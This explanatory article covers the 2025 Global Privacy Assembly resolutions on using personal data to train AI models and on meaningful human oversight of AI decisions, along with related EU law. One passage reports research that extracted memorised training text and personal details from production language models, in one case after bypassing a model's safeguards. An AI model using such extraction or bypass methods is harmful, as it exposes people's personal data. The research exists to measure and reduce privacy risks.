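# The 47th Global Privacy Assembly (Seoul, 2025) and its resolutions on AI

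## What the Global Privacy Assembly is and what it adopted in Seoul

The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) is the worldwide forum of data protection authorities, the public bodies that supervise and enforce privacy law. Its members meet once a year. At the 47th meeting, held in Seoul from 15 to 19 September 2025, they adopted three resolutions: one on using personal data to train AI models, one on human oversight of decisions that involve AI, and one on digital education. Personal data here means information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it is publicly available.

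Most of these authorities do several jobs. Of the 78 that answered the Global Privacy Assembly's *2023 GPA Census* (2024), 94% handled complaints and 95% ran investigations or enforcement. Most supervised government bodies as well as companies. In their own jurisdictions, 94% could compel an organisation to hand over information, 87% could ban a processing operation, 85% could make binding decisions in individual cases, and about three-quarters could impose fines. Almost all of those binding decisions could be appealed. The authorities ranged in size from two staff to more than a thousand. The GPA had 137 members at the time, so these figures cover only 57% of them, and the rest may differ.

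### Members and observers

The forum began in Bonn in 1979 as the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners and kept that name until 2019. The Global Privacy Assembly's *History of the Assembly* lists only five of the first 20 conferences as held outside Europe. The forum then set up procedures for taking collective positions. Members agreed on guidelines for resolutions in Venice in 2000 and an accreditation process in Paris in 2001, accredited the first 51 authorities in Cardiff in 2002, and adopted a first regular batch of five resolutions in Sydney in 2003.

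The Global Privacy Assembly now has over 140 members, though published figures differ, mostly because some of them are old. The history page and the Assembly's *Participation in the Assembly* both give "more than 130", which fits the census count of 137. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) gives over 140 authorities from more than 90 countries, and the Korean host gave 148 from 95. The Assembly's own list of accredited members has 150 entries, but it counts North Macedonia's authority twice and still includes four bodies that have withdrawn and the national institute that Mexico abolished in March 2025. Without those six entries the total is 144, or 145 with a Saudi authority that joined in 2026 and is missing from the list.

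Many of the members are not national bodies. Germany has 14 entries on the membership list, nearly all for its states, and the list also includes financial centres such as Dubai's and the commission that controls Interpol's files.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Rules and Procedures* (2024) set the conditions for joining. A member must be a public body with a legal foundation, and supervising privacy law must be one of its principal tasks. Its legislation must be compatible with the main international instruments on data protection. It also needs adequate powers and "appropriate autonomy and independence".

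That last condition delayed one application in Seoul. The Executive Committee, a seven-seat body that runs the GPA between meetings, had recommended admitting the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Accreditation Resolution* (2025), members questioned the authority's independence and gave it until the end of the year to send further documents on its board and governance. Morocco's authority put its objection to the delay on record. The committee circulated an updated recommendation in March 2026, nobody objected, and the Saudi authority became a member on 9 April. The authorities of Singapore, Jamaica and Ecuador were admitted without a similar delay.

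Observers do not have to meet these conditions. They may be public bodies that deal with privacy but do not qualify as members, international organisations working in the field, or organisations that give the GPA observer status in return. The ten new observers in Seoul included the World Bank, the digital rights group Access Now and WWF International.

### How a resolution comes about

The GPA makes its decisions in a closed session at each annual meeting. Only accredited members and observers may attend, apart from experts whom the Executive Committee invites for particular items. The host decides whether to also hold an open conference with companies, academics and civil society.

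A resolution is a text that the members adopt in closed session to state a common position. Any member or working group can propose one if it has at least four other co-sponsors, from different regions and legal traditions as far as possible. The sponsor must normally submit the draft at least eight weeks before the session, which leaves the other members time to propose amendments. The members debate the text and try to agree by consensus. If they can't, a majority of the votes cast is enough, excluding abstentions. Each country has one vote however many authorities it sends, so Germany's 14 entries on the list carry the same weight as Uganda's one. Members can ask for the adopted text to record their dissent.

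The resolutions are not law. The GPA has no legal personality, and its rules state that there is "no compelling need in the short-term" to give it one. The Executive Committee is responsible for ensuring that resolutions are applied, but the rules give it no means of forcing members to comply. They allow penalties for members that fail to pay membership fees, but not for members that ignore a resolution. They do require a resolution's sponsor to name a contact person for questions during the following year, and they encourage members to report what they have done at home as a result of the resolution.

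GPA resolutions are therefore not legally binding on companies. But a company can break the privacy law of France or Korea, and the authority that enforces that law may have voted for a resolution on how such laws apply to AI. The resolutions get their practical force from these authorities, though each can act only within its own statute, and its decisions can be appealed. *Global privacy commissioners adopt resolutions on AI*, Linkomies's report for a specialist privacy publisher, concludes that the resolutions "bear much weight" even though so broad a membership has difficulty agreeing on the more controversial matters. A text that some 140 authorities can accept is likely to be general, but such wide support makes it worth noticing.

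Unlike a resolution, a joint statement represents only the authorities that sign it. Under the GPA's rules, a statement issued between meetings cannot carry the GPA's name if more than 10% of members opt out or abstain. Members who still want it must publish it as their own. Twenty authorities signed a joint statement on AI in Seoul, alongside the resolutions.

### The Seoul meeting

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) hosted the meeting at the Grand Hyatt Seoul under the theme "Artificial Intelligence in Our Daily Lives: Data and Privacy Issues". It was the first GPA meeting in Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *World's Largest Personal Information Event to Be Held in Seoul* called it the second in Asia, after Hong Kong in 2017, but the GPA's own history also lists meetings in Hong Kong in 1999 and Jerusalem in 2010.

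The organisers expected more than 1,000 people, and the Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global Privacy Assembly discusses privacy norms for AI era* (2025) reported around 1,000 at the opening. The newspaper also reported that 148 organisations from 95 countries were present in Seoul, but that is the size of the whole membership and doesn't show how many delegations attended.

The first day was for side events, including a visit to Samsung's innovation museum and an "Open Source Day" with AI specialists from Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and the Korean internet company Naver. Two open days followed, on 16 and 17 September. Four officials from the office then preparing Taiwan's data protection commission give the fullest account of them, session by session, in *出席第 47 屆全球隱私大會 (Global Privacy Assembly, GPA) 出國報告* (何, 林 and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave one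 of the keynotes. Executives from Google and LG's AI research arm sat on a panel about AI agents, and people from Apple, TikTok, Meta and Microsoft spoke in other sessions.

In the opening keynote, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, warned about AI agents built into operating systems. Such an agent may have access to the data of every app on a device, which would let it bypass the protections of individual apps. Whittaker wanted app developers to have the right to block these agents.

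Two of the panels dealt with problems that also lie behind the AI resolutions. In the first, the PIPC's chair, Haksoo Ko, pointed out that AI models learn from data gathered all over the world, while data protection law stops at the border. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore added that many countries are in effect rule-takers and regulate lightly for fear of missing out on economic gains. The other panel, which included the chair of the European Data Protection Board and commissioners from Argentina and Ireland, discussed when processing personal data for AI is lawful. Many data protection laws require a legal basis for any processing of personal data, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest of the organisation. One of the hardest questions these authorities face is which legal basis, if any, covers the bulk collection of data to train a model.

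Before the meeting, Ko expressed hope that it would make Korea's policy direction "a central axis" of international discussion on data governance. The PIPC, as host, also wanted to move a debate long centred on Europe and the United States toward Asia. Korea's policy direction was friendly to industry. On the first day, the PIPC and a council of Korean privacy officers issued a declaration on combining AI growth with privacy, which 61 companies signed, according to MLex's *South Korea's PIPC, CPO joint declaration commits to AI growth* (2025). Korea also initiated the joint statement by twenty authorities, but the lead sponsors of the two AI resolutions were from Australia and Canada.

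The closed session took up the last two days. Besides adopting the resolutions, members heard reports from bodies such as the Council of Europe and the World Bank. They also elected Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, as the GPA's new chair, according to the Albanian Information and Data Protection Commissioner's *The 47th Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) takes place*.

### The three resolutions

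The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis gives the sponsors as follows.

| Subject of the resolution | Lead sponsor | Co-sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in the training of AI models, from the first pass to later adjustments | Office of the Australian Information Commissioner | 15 |
| Meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 13 |
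| Digital education, privacy and personal data protection | Infoem, the transparency and data protection institute of the State of Mexico | 7 |

All three resolutions comfortably exceeded the minimum of four co-sponsors. Bermuda's privacy authority co-sponsored all of them. The only abstention recorded in the published texts was by the US Federal Trade Commission.

The title of the first resolution lists three stages in which an AI model learns from data: pre-training, training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, the model first learns broadly from a very large collection of data. Fine-tuning later adjusts it for a particular use. The members hold that privacy law applies at every stage. In the second resolution, human oversight means human involvement throughout a decision-making process that uses an AI system. This includes human review, in which a person re-examines a decision after it is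 made.

The digital education resolution is the least concerned with AI. Its sponsor, Infoem, covers a single Mexican state. The Future of Privacy Forum describes Infoem as a new body that replaced Mexico's abolished national institute, but the GPA's list shows it as a member since 2015. In the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution adopted on Digital Education, Privacy and Personal Data Protection* (2025), members undertook to promote privacy and technological ethics in teaching from early childhood to university, and urged governments to ensure this teaching reaches vulnerable groups. Most of the text is optional suggestions for members, including training for teachers and parents, a data protection badge for schools, proportionate age checks online, and an end to making money from children's data in education. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, is mentioned once,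 in the preamble, where members affirm that it poses "specific risks to vulnerable groups" and call for an approach based on ethics and on privacy by design, which means building protection into a product from the start. The other passages on AI are broader and call for AI literacy in school programmes and for technical and ethical checks on bias in educational software. The resolution sets no specific conditions for using generative AI in a classroom.

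### Earlier texts on AI

The two AI resolutions had four predecessors, all listed in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions*. The first text with AI in its title was the 2018 Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence, which covered the technology as a whole. A 2020 resolution on accountability in the development and use of AI shifted the focus from ethics to responsibility and covered both those who build AI systems and those who use them. The 2023 meeting in Bermuda produced two narrower texts, one on generative AI systems and the other on AI in employment.

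The AI resolutions adopted in Seoul were narrower still, covering one stage of building a model and a single safeguard. The Future of Privacy Forum sees this as a departure from the general approach regulators had taken to AI. The 2018 and 2020 texts were general, but the move toward specific problems had already begun in Bermuda.

The think tank also points to the falling number of resolutions, from seven in 2023 to five in 2024 and three in 2025, as a sign that regulators have concentrated on AI. These counts match the GPA's list, if one leaves out the strategic plan that appears with the 2023 texts. But three of the seven texts from 2023 were internal business, on a library, an award and a new working group, and one of the five from 2024 dealt with the GPA's own rules. Without these, the counts are four, four and three. The 2022 meeting had also adopted just three resolutions. Two of the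 resolutions adopted in Bermuda in 2023 had AI in their titles, as did two of those adopted in Seoul in 2025, but none did in 2024.

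## The position that privacy law already governs AI training

In the training resolution, the GPA's members hold that existing privacy law already covers the training of AI models. If they are right, regulators can act without waiting for new AI laws, and developers can't treat the lack of such laws as permission. Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Assembly Resolution on collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) dates the resolution's adoption to 19 September 2025, the last day of the meeting.

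Seven of the 15 authorities that co-sponsored Australia's text apply EU data protection law: those of Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, France, Ireland and Italy, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions. The other eight came from Bermuda, Canada, Georgia, Hong Kong, New Zealand, the Philippines, Switzerland and the Canadian province of Ontario. The co-sponsors work under quite different statutes, which probably explains why the text leaves so much to the applicable law.

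### Concerns and commitments

In the preamble to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), the members object to four practices. The broadest is the indiscriminate use of personal data in training. The others include the mass collection of publicly available data, which PrivCom Bermuda's *PrivCom co-sponsors two AI-related resolutions at the 2025 GPA* calls "scraping", and training a model on data that a company gathered for another purpose.

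The last concern is "distilling data, including personal data, from AI models". The members don't define distilling. AI engineers use the word for training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which may pass on personal details that the first model learned. The phrase could also cover prompting a model until it outputs personal data.

In all four cases, the members object to the practice when it lacks "an appropriate legal basis". They have not called for an end to all scraping or reuse.

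The resolution ends with four commitments. The members agree that AI training falls under existing and emerging privacy law, and that everyone who uses personal data for it must comply. They will promote the principles to policymakers and to bodies such as the OECD and the UN, and will educate and supervise developers. They will coordinate enforcement on generative AI so that training meets a consistent standard. They will also share information about their work on education, compliance and enforcement. Only the first commitment is a position on the law. The other three concern the authorities' own work and have no deadlines or targets. The members concede in the preamble that they have limited resources compared with the companies they oversee.

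### The eight principles, applied to one model

The resolution's eight principles are old. The Future of Privacy Forum compares them to the OECD's data protection principles. The Assembly's members add an explanation of how the principles apply to AI training.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a language model on posts scraped from a public forum about home repairs. In one post from 2014, a woman using her real name asked how to fit a grab rail after a hip operation. The developer then fine-tunes the model on two years of customer-support chats from a broadband company, which will use the model to answer its customers.

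The first principle is a lawful and fair basis. The members say that the forum posts need a legal basis even though anyone can read them, and that the developer must consider what the posters could reasonably expect. A woman asking about a grab rail in 2014 is unlikely to have expected her post to help train a language model. But the members don't say whether that rules out using her post, or which legal basis would be sufficient. That depends on national law.

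Customers wrote to the broadband company to get their internet fixed, so training a model on their chats uses them for a new purpose. The members allow this if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the customer consents or the law authorises it. They add that the new use should also match people's reasonable expectations and have its own lawful basis. Training a model to answer the same company's customers is arguably compatible. That would be much harder to argue if the developer also sold the model to banks. The resolution contains no test for compatibility, so a regulator would have to find one in its own statute.

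Under data minimisation, the developer must use only the personal data that is reasonably necessary. It should consider whether it can train the model with less, or with none. It should strip names, account numbers and street addresses from the chats, because the model doesn't need them to learn how to restart a router. Personal data is harder to remove from the forum posts, because a story about a hip operation may identify someone even without a name.

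Under the first principle, datasets should be "accurate, complete and representative of the purpose of the processing". This is mostly compatible with minimisation if "complete" is read in relation to the purpose. The chats should cover all the common faults and all kinds of customers, but they needn't include everything the company knows about each customer. The two principles do conflict over bias. To find out whether the model serves older customers or non-native speakers worse, the developer may need the details that minimisation would remove. The members ask for both and don't say which should take priority.

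Transparency requires clear, timely information about the kinds of data used, their sources, how long the developer keeps them and who receives them. The broadband company can email its customers, but the developer probably has no address for the woman on the forum. The members don't say whether a notice on a website would be enough in her case.

The developer must take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, including using good datasets and testing the model's outputs. A model trained on a forum post that falsely accuses a plumber of fraud might repeat the accusation and name the plumber. The members accept that disclaimers may be appropriate for some high-risk uses, but they list them alongside testing, not as a replacement for it.

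The developer must protect the data at every stage and should have safeguards "to prevent and detect attempts to extract or reconstruct personal data". The last duty is specific to AI, and it means that securing the chat logs isn't enough if a stranger can get the same information by prompting the model.

Accountability applies to companies that build AI systems and to those that use them, because the members address both. Each company should document what it did to comply, for example in an impact assessment, which is a written study of the risks to the people concerned. The members suggest such assessments for "high-risk AI projects" but do not define high risk.

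The eighth principle covers individual rights, on which the members defer to national law. "Where provided by law", people must be able to find out how a developer used their data, and they should be able to object and to request deletion. The woman on the forum may therefore have a right to deletion in one country but not in another. Even where she has it, the members say only that she should be allowed to ask, not what the developer has to do to a model that has already learned from her post.

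### Whether legitimate interests can justify training

The developer in the example can't ask thousands of forum users for consent because it has no way of contacting them. Its best reply is that many privacy laws accept legitimate interests in place of consent, as long as the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh them. The developer can argue that building a useful product is a legitimate interest, that a language model needs far more text than anyone could collect by consent, and that using one old post among billions does its author little harm.

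The resolution does not mention legitimate interests or rule this argument out. European regulators had accepted a version of the argument nine months before the Seoul assembly. They did so through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, holds that a developer may rely on legitimate interests if it passes a three-step test.

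1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can count.
2. The processing must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive way of pursuing the interest exists. Regulators should look closely at the amount of personal data.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest.

In the example, the developer would easily pass the first step. It would probably fail the second if it left names and account numbers in the chats for no reason. Most of the dispute would be about the third, where people's reasonable expectations matter a lot. The EDPB's factors include whether the data was public, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether the person knows the data is online. These factors conflict in the example. The forum posts were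 public, which helps the developer, but the people who wrote them have never heard of it. The customers have a relationship with the broadband company, but their chats were private.

A developer that fails the third step can add protections and try again, but the EDPB counts only measures that go beyond what the GDPR requires. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, are more specific about these measures. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, developers are much more likely to pass if they filter and pseudonymise the data (replace names with codes), publish lists of the sites they scrape, offer an opt-out and take steps against memorisation. The privacy group EPIC urged the EDPB to go further.

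The general position hasn't changed since. In the final version of its *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), the EDPB says that legitimate interest is not a legal basis of "last resort", but that companies shouldn't choose it automatically because it looks less demanding. They must carry out and document the assessment before processing begins, so a developer can't scrape data first and write the justification later.

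A German court applied this reasoning to Meta's AI training in May 2025. Meta had announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, and a consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused, finding that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that training needed large amounts of data which nobody could reliably anonymise in full, and that no less intrusive method would work as well.

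In weighing the interests, the court acknowledged that the posts would include sensitive data and data about other people, some of them children. But Meta used only posts that were already public, had told users in advance, let them object or make their profiles private, and removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The court relied partly on the EDPB's opinion. Meta's notice, minimisation and opt-out, which reflect several of the Seoul principles, all counted in favour of allowing the training.

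The ruling has limits as a precedent. The court decided in urgent proceedings, after only a summary review. Meta was also using its own platforms, where it could notify people and give them a button to object. The developer in the example can do neither with the forum posts, so its case would be weaker.

### Getting personal data out of a trained model

An opt-out works best before training starts, because afterwards the developer can delete a forum post from its files, but the model may still be able to reproduce it.

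Researchers have repeatedly shown that models memorise some of their training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. Of the outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal details.

Training text could still be extracted from later products despite their safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing anything, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all three. A famous novel is also an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it appear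 all over the web and models memorise repeated text far more readily. A forum post that appears once is much less likely to be reproduced in full, but the developer can't assume that it won't be.

The surest way to remove a post's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model. "Unlearning" methods try to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. The model retained on average 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget when they used methods designed to keep it useful. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely, a routine step that saves memory, which shows that much of the knowledge had been hidden rather than erased. A developer that relies on such a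 method to promise deletion may be promising too much.

These results matter in law because the EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, whether someone extracts the data deliberately or obtains it by accident through ordinary queries. Developers would like to argue that privacy law stops applying once training is over because a finished model contains only numbers and no personal data, but the EDPB doesn't accept this as a general rule. Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, based on the developer's documentation.

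The Seoul resolution doesn't settle what happens to a model whose developer broke the law in training it. This also depends on whether the model holds personal data. If the developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it, the EDPB considers that the breach should not affect the model's later operation. If the model still holds personal data, the breach may make its use unlawful too. The broadband company would then be expected to have made appropriate checks before adopting the model, such as looking into where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement.

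### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to write the developers' argument into the GDPR. On 19 November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c in the package would confirm that legitimate interests can justify developing and operating AI. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor replied in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* that the article was unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already allows developers to rely on legitimate interests in some cases.

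The member states at first agreed with the regulators. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly rejected the article in a compromise text of 15 April. But on 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position that includes the provision under a new number, Article 88bis.

Commentators disagree about how much this would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, argues that developers would have a firmer legal footing but would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because that test is part of the legal basis itself. The Austrian privacy group noyb, in *AI*, calls the article a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make AI processing lawful automatically. Cornelißen's reading looks closer to the wording, since the article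 refers to the existing legal basis and doesn't create a new one. But noyb has a good point that the safeguards the Council added refer to duties and rights that already exist in the GDPR and would apply anyway.

The Council may even have weakened the proposed right to object. The industry group EAIF (2026) described the Commission's version as a right that companies could not override. The Council's version instead refers to the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which a company can override if it shows compelling grounds.

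The Council's text would also allow health information, such as the hip operation, in the training data only if the developer had not set out to collect it. A developer that found such information would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This is a realistic answer to the unlearning problem, though it accepts that the data may stay in the model.

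The second part concerns pseudonymised data. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The Council left the definition alone but added a rule that pseudonymised data is not personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. If the broadband company replaced its customers' names with codes before handing over the chats, privacy law and the eight principles might not apply to the developer at all for that part of the training. That would depend on whether the chats themselves revealed who the customers were, as free text often does.

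None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb says Germany supported it. Both may be partly right, because the German objections Rudl describes concerned cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so Germany could have voted against the package without opposing the AI article. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiations with the Council and the Commission. In early October its political groups were still far from agreement, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Until the law changes, EU developers who rely on legitimate interests must justify each use of personal data under the existing three-step test.

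## The position that human oversight must be meaningful

Organisations that use AI to make decisions about people often have an employee approve the result. In the oversight resolution, the GPA's members hold that this approval is a safeguard only if the employee has the time, knowledge and authority to reject the result.

Canada's privacy commissioner submitted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) on behalf of the assembly's AI working group. The 13 co-sponsors were the privacy authorities of Argentina, Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Guernsey, Hong Kong, Ireland, the Isle of Man, Korea, Switzerland and the Canadian provinces of British Columbia and Ontario, plus the European Data Protection Supervisor. Bermuda's authority said it had co-sponsored two AI-related resolutions in Seoul, but it isn't on the published list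 of co-sponsors for this one.

The text came from an item on "human review of AI systems" in the working group's 2024–2025 work plan. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (July 2025) describes a draft that urged organisations to appoint "only" overseers with the necessary competence and training. The adopted version omits "only". The US Federal Trade Commission, a member of the group, abstained.

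The Assembly's members make four commitments, none of which has a deadline. They will promote a common understanding of meaningful oversight. They urge organisations to appoint competent overseers and give them tools that make an AI system's output understandable. Through the working group, they will share good practice and develop resources for data protection authorities. They will also keep promoting technology that makes AI decisions easier to explain.

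### Oversight and review

The Assembly's members consider human oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can get help only after a decision has already affected them. An organisation therefore can't satisfy them with an appeals process alone, because human review, in which the person affected can put their case, comes after the decision. The members also want people to be able to request a timely review of automated decisions that may significantly affect their rights, so careful checking beforehand doesn't replace review.

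One reason to involve a human is to catch errors, and another is to give people a say in decisions about themselves. Min argues in *The ADM moment* that the first reason becomes less persuasive as AI becomes more accurate than people, while the second doesn't depend on accuracy. The Seoul resolution relies on both. Most of its advice on oversight is about catching errors, but a chance to be heard could still matter to someone whose claim the system had correctly refused.

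### Why a signature is not enough

The most legally significant passage is in the preamble, where the members note that some laws give people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. They add that a decision counts as fully automated "in the absence of sufficient and meaningful human oversight".

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known law of this kind. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. It must also provide safeguards.

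European regulators don't accept that a human has made a decision if an organisation merely has someone click "approve" on every result. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the GDPR, explains the word "solely" in Article 22 as the absence of meaningful human intervention. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) recommends the EU's guidelines on the same point, which require an organisation to ensure that oversight is more than a token gesture. An organisation with a token reviewer must therefore meet one of the exceptions in Article 22 or make the review meaningful.

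The Seoul recital brings this reading into a worldwide forum, though it doesn't create a right in countries whose laws lack one. Its wording is also a little confused. The members describe the necessary oversight as providing for the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Under the GDPR, these rights are safeguards for permitted automated decisions, not part of the test of whether a decision is automated. Read literally, the recital would make a decision fully automated if a careful official made it but offered no appeal, which the members probably didn't mean.

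Article 22 will get more attention soon. According to Min, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement.

### 72 seconds per decision

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to recommend whether to grant, reduce or refuse housing benefit. One overseer has to approve or change 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, or 63 with an hour's break.

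The members list six considerations that may affect whether oversight is meaningful: agency, clarity of role, knowledge, resources, timing and evaluation. They don't set a minimum time per case or say how many of the six an organisation must satisfy, so 72 seconds isn't automatically too short. It may be enough to confirm that a salary is above the income limit, but it won't be enough to work out whether a claimant's partner has really moved out.

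The agency most obviously lacks resources, which include sufficient time and a reasonable workload. If a proper check takes ten minutes on average, one person can do 48 a day and the agency needs nine overseers. The members also want overseers to have information about the system's training and logic, colleagues to consult and, where appropriate, access to the person affected. A five-minute call to a claimant would use up the time for four other cases.

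The overseer needs knowledge of both housing benefit and the system. For example, if the system handles irregular incomes badly, the overseer should know to check claims from seasonal workers more carefully. They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

The overseer's role must also be clear. They might be checking a decision the system has made, accepting or changing its recommendation, or using its output as one piece of evidence for their own decision. Making their own decision takes much more work, and the agency can't honestly claim that overseers do this if they spend only 72 seconds on each case.

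In the resolution, agency means that the overseer has real control and can disagree without fear of repercussions, so a formal power to override isn't enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Client advisers could change the result, but the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes excessive workloads, poor training and, in some places, managers who discouraged or prohibited changes.

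The members want organisations to evaluate overseers on whether they did the job diligently, not on how the decision turned out. A quota of 400 cases discourages careful review, because approving a recommendation is usually quicker than rejecting it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, had a similar problem. According to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. The members insist that the organisation remains accountable for the final decision, so the agency couldn't blame its overseer for the errors.

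Finally, the overseer must be able to act in time. If the agency stops a payment and checks the decision a month later, the claimant may already be behind on the rent.

### Testing the overseer

The resolution also suggests eight measures. Before the system goes into use, the agency should describe the oversight in its impact assessment, explain to overseers what their judgement is meant to add, train them to recognise bias, and design the process with their help. The design should account for "anchoring", in which the first piece of information someone sees influences their judgement too much. As one remedy, the EDPS discusses having overseers record their own view before they see the system's output.

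Once the system is running, the agency should have a way to escalate difficult cases, and it may want the system to hold high-risk decisions until someone has checked them. Overseers should document their decisions, especially when they reject the system's, so that the agency can find repeated errors. But extra paperwork for disagreeing could make a busy overseer less likely to disagree, so it would be safer to ask for a short reason whether the overseer agrees or disagrees.

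The last two measures are to look for patterns in the outcomes and to test the oversight. The members suggest testing it by "secret shopping", in which an organisation gives an overseer deliberately wrong decisions to see whether they notice.

Say the agency plants 50 errors and the overseer catches 30, which is 60%. With such a small test, the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 72%. If the system gets 5% of its real cases wrong, it makes 20 errors a day. At 60%, the overseer would catch 12 and miss 8, so the agency would issue about 2,000 wrong decisions over 250 working days.

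Even this may be optimistic, since real errors can be harder to spot than planted ones. The test also doesn't measure how often the overseer wrongly rejects correct recommendations. If the overseer rejected 2% of the 380 correct ones, they would add seven or eight errors a day and undo more than half of the good they did.

The members don't say what score would be acceptable, but the agency could repeat the test with ten minutes per case. If the overseer then caught 45 of the 50, the workload would be the problem.

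Planted errors are more informative than the rate at which people agree with a system, because the agency knows the correct answer when it plants an error. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could mean that officers trusted it blindly, or that it was usually right.

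X-ray screening already uses a version of this method. Software shows operators images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells them whether they spotted each one. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also includes setting a maximum workload per shift, but gives no number.

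### What the experiments found

The EDPS published its report on human oversight on 23 September 2025, four days after the Seoul meeting ended. Since the EDPS co-sponsored the resolution and co-chairs the working group, the report isn't independent support for the members' position. But it cites experiments by other researchers, some with discouraging results.

The largest is a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about recruitment and lending. Some participants saw an AI system's recommendations and others didn't. Only one of the two systems used was designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS, participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. This supports the members' emphasis on what an organisation rewards,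 but also suggests that a human won't reliably remove a system's bias.

Even experts with full authority to disagree with an AI system can accept its mistakes. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The study was small, and this result doesn't establish whether radiologists do better or worse overall with a system that is usually right.

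The evidence on explanations, in which the members place a lot of hope, is mixed. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other research cited by the EDPS found that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. An explanation given to the benefit overseer could therefore help or mislead them, so the agency would have to test it.

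None of these experiments tested the resolution's measures together. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to system failures during training reduced automation bias, so some of the measures probably help. But the EDPS also calls for standard ways of measuring oversight, which regulators don't yet have. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds a similar gap in EU law, which requires human oversight but doesn't specify its quality in enough detail.

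### Flawed systems and samples

Critics make the more basic objection that a human in the process can make a bad system look acceptable. An organisation may also test the system less carefully because it expects someone to catch the mistakes, and if the system then harms people, the overseer is easy to blame. The EDPS also warns that relying on human operators as the last safeguard risks "legitimizing defective and controversial systems". It would reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

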